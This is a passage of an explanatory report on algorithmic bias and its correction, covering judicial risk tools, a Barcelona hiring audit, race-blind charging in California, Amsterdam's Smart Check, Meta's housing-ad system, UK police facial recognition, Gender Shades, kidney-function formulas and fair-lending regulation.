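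Judges also departed from the scores to protect young people. The tool rated defendants under 23 as risky because young people reoffend more often. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool in every case would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 points relative to older ones, but the actual increase was 4 points. Many judges regard youth as a reason for leniency, which the tool did not take into account. Someone who considers this leniency legitimate will see these overrides as human oversight working well.

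It is therefore hard to say whether judges should follow such tools more closely. Doing so would have narrowed the racial gap in Kentucky but might have widened it slightly in Virginia, although the Virginia estimate is uncertain. The published version of the Virginia study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), finds that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

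### When advice narrows human disparities

Algorithmic advice can make people's decisions more equal. The fair model in the Joint Research Centre's experiment removed participants' gender preference, even though they followed its advice loosely. In the pandemic loan programme, Black-owned firms got a larger share of loans from small banks after those banks automated their processing.

Two conditions probably matter. The advice has to be less biased on the characteristic in question than the people receiving it, and those people have to follow it about equally for every group or have little opportunity not to. The automated banks met the second condition by leaving less of the processing to staff. Kentucky didn't meet it because the judges who responded most to the advice saw mostly white defendants.

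These conditions aren't sufficient, since the fair model in the experiment had no effect on bias by nationality. They aren't always necessary either. In child welfare, caseworkers' overrides may have reduced the racial disparities in an algorithm's recommendations, so banning overrides could remove a useful correction.

### What laws can expect from human review

The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Colorado's new statute offers some people a human review after an adverse decision. A reviewer can catch an individual mistake, such as a CV the software misread. But discrimination often shows up only as a difference between groups, which a reviewer can't see by looking at one file at a time.

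Warning reviewers about bias is probably not enough, because the professionals in the European experiment had received a warning. In follow-up interviews with Gaudeul and colleagues, 13 of them said it would help to have clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An employer that wants its recruiters to challenge the software therefore needs to tell them so.

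The most useful legal requirement would probably be to record both the model's recommendation and the final decision, and to compare the two by group. Suppose the corrected warehouse software recommends 50 men and 50 women from equal numbers of applicants, and recruiters reject 10 of the men and 20 of the women. The software's impact ratio is 1.0, but the ratio after human review is 30/40, or 0.75, so an audit of the software alone would not detect the disparity.

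An employer should make this comparison for each recruiter, which can reveal one who treats men and women differently. It should also make the comparison for all recruiters together, which can reveal a pattern like the one in Kentucky, where most of the gap came from differences between decision-makers.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies less scrutiny when people have discretion over a decision, even though that discretion can itself introduce disparities.

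### Where gaps arose at a Barcelona employment agency

A model is often only one stage in a longer process. Barcelona Activa, the public employment agency, uses commercial software to shortlist candidates for employers, and its process has seven stages. In the August 2026 audit, Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

| Stage | What happens | What the audit could measure |
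|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | The employer sets the pay, hours and requirements | Pay and hours, but not whether the requirements were fair |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst at the agency takes the vacancy | Nothing about individual analysts |
| 3. Search terms | The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters | Nothing, because the agency keeps no record |
| 4. Search | TalentClue, the software, finds and ranks profiles | Not how it ranks them |
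| 5. Results | The analyst sees the matching profiles | Who matched, but not who was left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst picks candidates | Shortlisting rates by sex, age and origin |
| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and hires | Recorded hires, with no systematic data on outcomes |

Overall, the process looked equal. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of recorded hires, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The hiring figure is also the least reliable.

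The gaps appeared in the middle of the process and in the better jobs. For full-time vacancies, the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time vacancies, the ratio was 1.03. The lowest-paid jobs showed no clear gap, but the ratio was 0.79 in mid-salary jobs and 0.83 in the best-paid ones. The vacancies women matched with also had minimum salaries €1,147 lower on average than men's. This kind of salary gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors, so women's concentration in lower-paying sectors doesn't fully explain it.

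Shortlisting widened some gaps and narrowed others. In property and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In health care, where they were already the majority, their share rose by 4.9 points. In 15 of the 20 sectors, shortlisting made no clear difference. Differences between age groups were smaller among recorded hires than on the shortlists. But the data included no one aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force, and no test of shortlisting rates would reveal their absence. The agency may have failed to reach them, analysts' searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or whoever prepared the data may have left them out.

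The gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which alone would have halved the gap to about 3.3 points. Since the gap shrank further, women's chances relative to men's probably did improve, but the audit found no documented change to the process that would explain why.

The audit can't identify the cause of any of these gaps. The records contain no data on candidates' skills or experience, so some differences may reflect qualifications. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs because analysts do the matching, but analysts may know who wants part-time work. The audit also didn't include a corrected model, so it can't show whether a later stage would undo a correction.

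TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody records whether they use these filters. Even if the vendor made its ranking perfectly fair, an analyst could exclude every woman with one filter, and an audit of the ranking would not detect it.

### Hiding race from prosecutors

If people treat groups differently, one alternative to correcting the advice they receive is to hide which group a person belongs to. California passed a law in 2022 requiring prosecutors to make their first decision on whether to charge someone without seeing the person's race. They read the police report after software or staff have removed names, skin colour and explicit mentions of race.

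Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, software they built that uses a language model to remove this information. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Of the state's 58 counties, 29 reported using bc2 and 17 used something else. Five said they were not complying, and seven didn't reply.

The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states. In a sample of 1,067, bc2 left 3.3% of reports with at least one item that the law requires prosecutors' offices to remove. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the team used the same sample to find and fix errors.

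They then tested whether a reader could still guess the arrested person's race. A language model rated the racial clues in 1,445 reports, and a statistical model used the ratings to predict whether the person was white. The score below is the chance that, given a random white person and a random non-white person from the same county, the statistical model rates the non-white person as more likely to be non-white. Random guessing would score 0.5.

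| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.82 |
| The report without what the law requires offices to remove | 0.70 |
| The report without everything that bc2 is designed to remove, including locations | 0.63 |
| Only basics such as the county and the alleged offence | 0.53 |

If redaction could not lower the score below that of the basics, the legal requirement removes about two-fifths of the remaining racial information, and bc2 removes about two-thirds. Both figures are for software that makes no mistakes. The developers' advice that California should also require the removal of locations seems sound, even though it favours their own product.

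The study measures what prosecutors could infer about race, not whom they charge. An experienced prosecutor may notice clues that a language model misses, or may pay less attention to clues than the model does. Evidence of racial bias in charging decisions is also mixed, and where there is no bias, hiding race can't reduce it. Redaction would not correct bias in whom the police arrested or what they wrote. The team has completed a randomised trial of charging decisions, which should provide a much better test, but the paper does not include the results.

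Walia and colleagues also suggest that anonymising suspects could cause harm. In a county where most arrested people belong to a disadvantaged group, prosecutors might assume that every anonymous suspect does too, and level down by treating everyone more harshly.

### Fair today, unequal later

Even if everyone follows the corrected model, its decisions can affect groups differently over time, which computer scientists call delayed impact. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups and approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. It approves 600 people in group A and 300 in group B. To equalise the approval rates, it approves another 300 people in group B.

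A borrower who repays gains 50 points on her credit score, and one who defaults loses 100.

| Extra borrowers in group B | Chance of repaying | Average change in credit score |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 75% | 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = +12.5 |
| Next 200 | 50% | 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25 |

The approval rates are now equal, but the 300 extra borrowers lose an average of 12.5 points each. When they apply again, more of them will fall below the bank's cut-off, and the gap in approvals may return or widen. If the bank had approved only the first 100, the gap would have closed by a third and those borrowers' scores would have risen on average. On these figures, an extra loan improves a borrower's expected score only if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

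The result depends on whether the bank's predictions are right. If the bank has underestimated group B, and the last 200 borrowers actually have a 70% chance of repaying, their scores rise by 5 points on average and the full correction helps. A regulator can't tell which case applies from approval rates at the time of lending, so it would need the bank to track repayments and later applications.

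Bail can work in a similar way. McKay notes that people can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. Kentucky's 2011 scoring rules added two points for a first misdemeanour conviction, one for having no verified means of support, and two for having no settled local address. A defendant with a score of 9 who couldn't pay bail, lost her job and home, and pleaded guilty could therefore score 14 after her next arrest. That would move her from moderate to high risk, and the recommendation against money bail would no longer apply to her. If judges set money bail more often for Black defendants, this would happen to more of them, even if officials calculated every score correctly.

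## What happened in live systems

In each of the five cases below, people found a disparity in a real system, tried to correct it, and measured the result. No AI statute forced any of the corrections, so the cases also show what else makes organisations act. Disparities clearly fell in two of the cases, but the five are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they are weak evidence of how often corrections work.

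### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

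The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and number of past addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

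The figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, a newsroom that investigates such systems, wrote its own tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned the totals. For the original model they included these:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
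| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who had done nothing wrong | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose the second row as its definition of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often. On the third row, the false positive rate, the difference was 70%, and on the fourth, Dutch applicants did worse. The table implies that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. So even if the model had met the city's definition by wrongly flagging equal shares of both groups, among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 30% more likely to face an investigation.

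The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers reweighted the training data to weaken the link between non-Western nationality and deserving an investigation. On the earlier applications, this nearly equalised the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged. The developers did not try to correct any other disparity. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened that gap. The city told reporters that it had not checked for bias against parents.

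The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, got the city to drop several variables, including age, but still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. The council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

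From June to August 2023 the reweighted model scored nearly 1,600 live applications. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

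The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. More than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice. This probably explains why the model flagged too many people, a problem that a higher cut-off would have fixed, but not why it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. Chance may have played a part. If the applicants were evenly split, with 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women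 would be a difference of 2.2 percentage points, which is too small to rule out chance. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, and wanted another 12 months to find out.

Some people see the city's decision to stop as governance working, which is reasonable. The city tested the system before and during use, published what it was doing, let outsiders in, and stopped before many people could be harmed. The outcome supports monitoring in particular, since the model had passed its last test before the pilot. It is harder to argue that governance reduced discrimination, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same pattern seen in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the choice "a bit like no decision".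 The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

Smart Check's risk-based governance was internal policy, because the pilot ended before the EU adopted the AI Act. Politics also mattered. A few years earlier, a scandal over a childcare benefits algorithm had brought down the Dutch government. Groot Wassink later told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised a pilot with an enormously biased algorithm. A city without that history, or without a council asking questions, might have continued the pilot despite the same test results.

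### Meta's housing advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook can aim a housing advert at everyone in a city and still reach mostly one race, because Meta's software decides who in that audience sees it. The US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, a 1968 civil rights law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justice Department finalizes compliance metrics for Meta's (formerly Facebook) target advertising system* (2023) says Meta's central promise in the June 2022 settlement was to build a new Variance Reduction System, so that the people who see a housing advert more closely match the audience the advertiser chose.

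Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. Each time a user could see an advert, Meta runs an automatic auction, in which an advert's value depends on three things:

value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Meta normally sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget. The new system regularly checks who has seen a housing advert so far. If women have seen too little of it, the system raises the bid for users it expects to narrow the gap, or lowers it for others. It doesn't receive any individual's sex or race.

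The settlement measures the gap by impressions, or single showings of an advert. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the impressions and its share of the eligible audience. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men get 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta had to keep the variance under 10% for a set share of its housing adverts, and under 5% for a smaller share. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas.

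An outside monitor, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked the results every four months. The figures below cover adverts with at least 300 impressions and come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports (2023 and 2024).

| Share of adverts with variance of | Early 2023: required | Achieved | Summer 2024: required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less, by sex | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
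| 5% or less, by sex | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| 10% or less, by estimated race | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| 5% or less, by estimated race | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, and the results improved as the targets rose. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied. Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, although the Justice Department had to agree to the choice. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data, where the random noise that Meta adds to protect users' privacy cut the measured share of adverts within the 5% limit from 54% to 33%. This suggests that the noise, at least, did not make Meta's results look better than they were.

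The monitor's figures don't show how many adverts would have met the limits without the new system. Imana and colleagues tested this by running 36 pairs of identical adverts for a day each, at $20 apiece. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. Meta requires genuine housing adverts to carry the label, so they used adverts for things like hair products, golf and university courses. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was always below 10%, and below 5% in 15 comparisons. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system.

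This is good evidence that the system changes who sees an advert, but perhaps not of exactly how well it meets its target. The researchers couldn't see the target for their adverts, so they estimated it from the adverts' average delivery with the system on. Estimating it this way makes those adverts look close to the target almost automatically.

The more serious objections concern what the settlement equalises. Suppose an advert for a flat appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women have equal numbers of impressions, so the variance is zero if they make up equal shares of the eligible audience, but 100 men and only one woman have seen the advert. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) adds that Meta can meet the targets by levelling down, and the experiments suggest that this happens. Averaged over all the pairs, switching the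 system on reduced the number of people an advert reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.0%. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product advert, both groups saw less of it. Imana and colleagues blame Meta's design, because when they split an advertiser's budget instead, every group saw more of the adverts than under Meta's system, at a lower cost.

The targets also count every advert equally, however many people see it. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If housing adverts have a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for viewers' race on larger adverts while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers don't say that Meta did this, and the monitor could easily check.

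Of the five cases, this is the clearest in which legal pressure changed a live system. A lawsuit under an old anti-discrimination law led to numerical targets that rose over time and a monitor who reported on them. Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, without binding targets, and the same researchers compared the results. With no correction, 60% to 65% of the people who saw the hair-product advert were Black. The figure was 43% to 44% when the advert was labelled as housing, but still 55% to 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit advert. The correction was much weaker where nobody could enforce it, although the company and the technology were the same. Such comparisons are rare, but this one is only suggestive because the researchers tested a single advert on three audiences.

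The outputs show a real reduction, but fewer people may also have heard about each home. Nobody has measured whether the reduction helped more Black families or more women find homes.

### Police facial recognition in the UK

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million photos taken of people in custody. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each custody photo a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. A trained operator and then an investigator look at the results, which officers are supposed to treat as leads, never as evidence.

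The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software for the government. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, balanced by sex and ethnic group. In some searches, the person was in the database and the software should have found them. In the others, the person wasn't, so any result above the threshold was a false match.

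| Threshold | Right person found | False matches: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database produced a false match about 100 times as often as a search for a white woman. That ratio is imprecise because there were hardly any false matches for white women, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.85, the remaining differences were too small to be statistically significant.

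A false match puts someone other than the woman in the picture at risk, usually a person of the same sex and ethnic group whose custody photo is in the database and who may now become a suspect. The laboratory also found that who the police search for can affect the mix of suspects more than the software's bias does, so a fair algorithm would not by itself produce equal outcomes.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for matches. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from the council's documents that the change greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and a month later the council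 reversed the decision.

The forces' complaint has some merit. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven in every hundred correct matches, but the volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well lit. Real pictures are often blurred, so even correct matches get lower scores, and a high threshold discards more of them. But a possible match may be the wrong person, and nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct, so we can't tell from the fall from 56% to 14% how many useful leads the police gave up.

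The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but it is probably about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office says that at the police's setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches, and in the laboratory's test it did so only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below. The differences between groups were large at those thresholds. The Home Office says the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

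The government published the laboratory's test in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, then said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the database was running a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company had since updated several times.

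The Home Office relied on two defences, a replacement algorithm and human checks. It had bought the replacement by December 2025, and said police could use it at settings with no significant differences between groups. It told Wilding and Boffey that it expected the new algorithm to be in operation in 2026. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said forces could start using it from 2027.

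The human checks have been less reliable than the government suggested. In November 2026 the police inspectorate published a review that the Home Office had requested. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match wasn't evidence, and some acted on one without enough further checks. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a false match.

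Police also use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for wanted people. One force, Essex Police, paused its cameras after academics found that they were significantly more likely to identify Black people, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The force worked with the vendor on the software, commissioned further research and revised its procedures. It then said it was confident enough to start again, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

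An assessment of the police database found a disparity and a simple correction reduced it, but the disparity returned because the people who used the system preferred more leads. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality, but that duty sets no maximum gap, and no regulator had to approve the reversal. Publicity came more than a year later, after the purchase of the new algorithm, so it can't explain that purchase. It probably did help bring about the proposed laws that the Home Office announced in November 2026, which would require independent bias testing and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology. If Parliament passes them, a police council would find it harder to reverse a correction quietly, provided that the new rules cover the threshold as well as the software.

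### Face-analysis software after Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, examined commercial software that guesses from a photo whether a person is a man or a woman. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

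Buolamwini and Gebru named the three companies, and the results got a lot of press coverage. All three released new versions. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Error rate for darker-skinned women | First audit, 2017 | Second audit, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
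| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group for which they had done worst, without making their products worse for everyone else. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. In the second audit, Amazon and Kairos had about the same error rates for darker-skinned women as the named companies had a year earlier.

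The comparison with Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, makes it much more likely that the audit caused the improvement. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, those two should have improved as well. But the researchers have no earlier figures for them, so they can't calculate how the gap changed at either company, and both may have improved from an even worse start. The companies named in the first audit also knew which kind of photos the auditors had used and could have concentrated on those, so a fair result on portraits of politicians may not carry over to other pictures.

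No rule required these companies to test or correct anything, so publicity is the best explanation, probably along with the fear of losing customers. Biometric Update also credits *Gender Shades* with prompting the US standards agency NIST to start assessing, at the end of 2019, how face recognition performs for different groups. But publicity didn't reach every system. The software in the British police database dates from 2020, two years after *Gender Shades*, and does a different task, matching faces instead of guessing sex. Its gap for Black women persisted without public attention until 2025.

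The audit measured errors on a benchmark and did not track what happened to people whose sex the software misclassified. It is strong evidence that companies can reduce a disparity quickly once they want to, but it does not test premise four, fairer outcomes for people.

### Kidney function and transplant waiting times

Doctors usually estimate kidney function rather than measure it directly, using a formula based on age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Until recently, most American laboratories also used race. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, higher kidney function at the same creatinine level. The formula affects people in the same way as a risk score, though it involves no machine learning.

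The adjustment could delay a transplant. In the US, an adult starts to accumulate waiting time for a donated kidney when she begins dialysis or when her estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, and waiting time counts heavily in deciding who gets a kidney. Suppose two women of the same age have identical blood tests, and the formula gives both a result of 18 before adjusting for race. The white woman starts to accumulate waiting time immediately. The formula multiplies the Black woman's result by 1.159 because of her race, which is disparate treatment. Her result becomes 20.9, so she has to wait until her kidneys get worse.

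In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that did not include race. The national transplant network then banned race-based formulas for its waiting list in 2022. The ban helped future patients but did not restore the waiting time that people already on the list had lost. The network therefore required every kidney transplant hospital, within a year of January 2023, to identify Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and backdate their waiting time.

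The Associated Press reported in April 2024, using the network's figures, that more than 14,300 Black candidates had been credited with additional waiting time by mid-March, an average of two years each. This moved them up the list, and more than 2,800 of them had received a kidney transplant. These figures record actual outcomes for patients. The hospital software that used cost as a stand-in for illness had a similar fault, but its best-known figure is a calculation of who would have received help.

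Some of these 2,800 patients would have received a kidney anyway, so the figure doesn't measure extra transplants. The supply of donated kidneys is also limited, so when one candidate moves up, others wait longer. The change therefore redistributed transplants and probably added few. This isn't levelling down, because it gave back waiting time that people had lost. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare transplant rates for Black and other candidates before and after the change, while allowing for everything else that changed in those years.

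Removing race didn't make the formula equally accurate for everyone. When Lesley Inker and colleagues introduced the new version in 2021, they found that the old one overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units for Black participants and 0.5 for everyone else. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 for Black people and overestimates it by 3.9 for others. The gap between the groups' errors therefore grew from about 3 units to 7.5 and reversed direction. An underestimate is less harmful than an overestimate for a Black patient who needs a kidney transplant, because it gets her onto the waiting list sooner, but it could mean too low a dose for one who needs a drug that doctors dose by kidney function.

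Doctors and medical students started this change by campaigning against the adjustment for years, and some hospitals dropped it before the task force reported. But the backdating came from a binding rule with a deadline, which required every transplant hospital to search its records for the people affected. The rule banned one formula and specified what hospitals had to do for the patients that formula had held back. It didn't classify systems by risk or require a written assessment.

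## Which kinds of regulation change what firms do?

Premise five is that the rules cause the improvement. Hardly anyone has tested this for AI rules by comparing firms under a rule with similar firms outside it. The next best evidence comes from older US laws on lending and employment. It favours routine inspection, in which a supervisor checks firms whether or not anyone has complained.

Suppose a lender's model approves Black applicants at 75% of the rate for white applicants, and a slightly less accurate model would raise that to 90%. Four common kinds of regulation give the lender different reasons to switch.

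| Design | What the lender has to fear | How it could keep the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an audit | Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses the published figure | Publish the 0.75, or decide that the rule doesn't apply |
| Keeping a risk programme | A regulator who finds the paperwork incomplete | Document the gap and call it acceptable |
| Liability after harm | Losing a lawsuit | Bet that nobody sues, or that a court accepts its reasons |
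| Routine inspection | An examiner who asks for the tests and the search for alternatives | Search too weakly to find the fairer model |

New York City's hiring law relies on publication, and most of the employers that students checked had published nothing. Publicity did change the behaviour of the face-analysis companies tested in *Gender Shades*, but outsiders chose those companies and published the results themselves. A risk programme instead requires a firm to show that it follows a process, so the firm gains little from a process that finds more problems.

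Liability can produce strong remedies, as Meta's housing settlement did, but it reaches few systems. Chien and colleagues searched legal databases, regulators' websites and the wider web up to May 2025, and found 15 US civil actions with a properly argued claim of algorithmic discrimination. They must have missed some, but 15 is tiny compared with the number of systems in use. Fines can also be small. Meta's was $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, though rebuilding its advertising system presumably cost it far more.

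Liability can even discourage testing, because a plaintiff may later use the results. If no law requires a test, a cautious lawyer may advise against it. Under routine inspection, a lender that expects an examiner to ask for test results takes a greater risk by not testing than by testing.

### Fair lending programmes

US law has banned discrimination in credit for about 50 years, and lenders have used algorithms for most of that time. Fair lending regulation is probably the closest long-running example of what risk-based AI laws are trying to create. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how lenders comply.

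In lending, the two most important statutes are the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers credit of all kinds. Borrowers can sue under both, and financial regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can examine a lender without suspecting it of anything and tell it to fix any problems they find. In employment, by contrast, the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints.

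A typical lender's programme has four steps:

1. **Rate the model's risk.** A model that decides who gets a loan, or at what price, rates higher than one that barely affects customers.
2. **Review its inputs.** Staff remove race and other protected characteristics and look for close proxies. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables.
3. **Test the riskiest models for disparate impact.** Except in mortgage lending, lenders generally don't have applicants' own statements of their race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.
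4. **Search for a less discriminatory alternative** if the test shows a disparity.

All the participants from lenders covered by these laws described a dedicated fair lending team. They credited examinations for most of these teams' work. One lawyer said the lender searched for alternatives "more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than out of worry about lawsuits, and that without the legal risk it wouldn't even review its models. Lawsuits still helped indirectly, because fair lending teams used news of other lenders' settlements to persuade their colleagues.

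The interviews also allow a rough comparison between lenders and insurers. One outside specialist who knew the insurance industry saw no regular bias testing there and expected none until a law required it. This fits the view that supervision causes the testing, though it is one person's impression, and insurers and lenders differ in many other ways.

### Why a programme may leave the disparity in place

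Many participants looked for fairer models mainly or only by removing one input at a time, retraining the model, and checking whether the disparity had shrunk. That suited the small models of the past, but in a complex model, removing one input changes little because the others often contain the same information. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

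The lender also decides how much accuracy it will give up to make a model fairer, and some lenders accept no loss. One participant described modellers who would reject a fairer model because it scored 0.49 and the current one scored 0.50 on a standard measure of how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. Two participants considered it inconsistent to refuse such a small loss when a lender might let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it.

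Even when the team finds a good alternative, an executive can refuse it and accept the legal risk. The team then spends much of its time writing a memo to justify the disparity to examiners. One engineer described a large gap between wanting to show regulators that a search was done and wanting the search to succeed. One lender often didn't test ordinary credit models at all, because it was confident it could defend them as common practice.

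Fear of disparate treatment claims also gets in the way. Many lenders withhold racial data, and even the test results, from the people who build the models. An engineer said modellers were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender let its modellers use an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it, so that they couldn't work out applicants' race by trial and error.

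Regulators share responsibility for these weaknesses. They never specified which test to use or how much performance a lender should give up. Some lenders used that freedom to try better methods, while others did the minimum. According to one engineer, lenders tested mainly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also covers other characteristics such as age.

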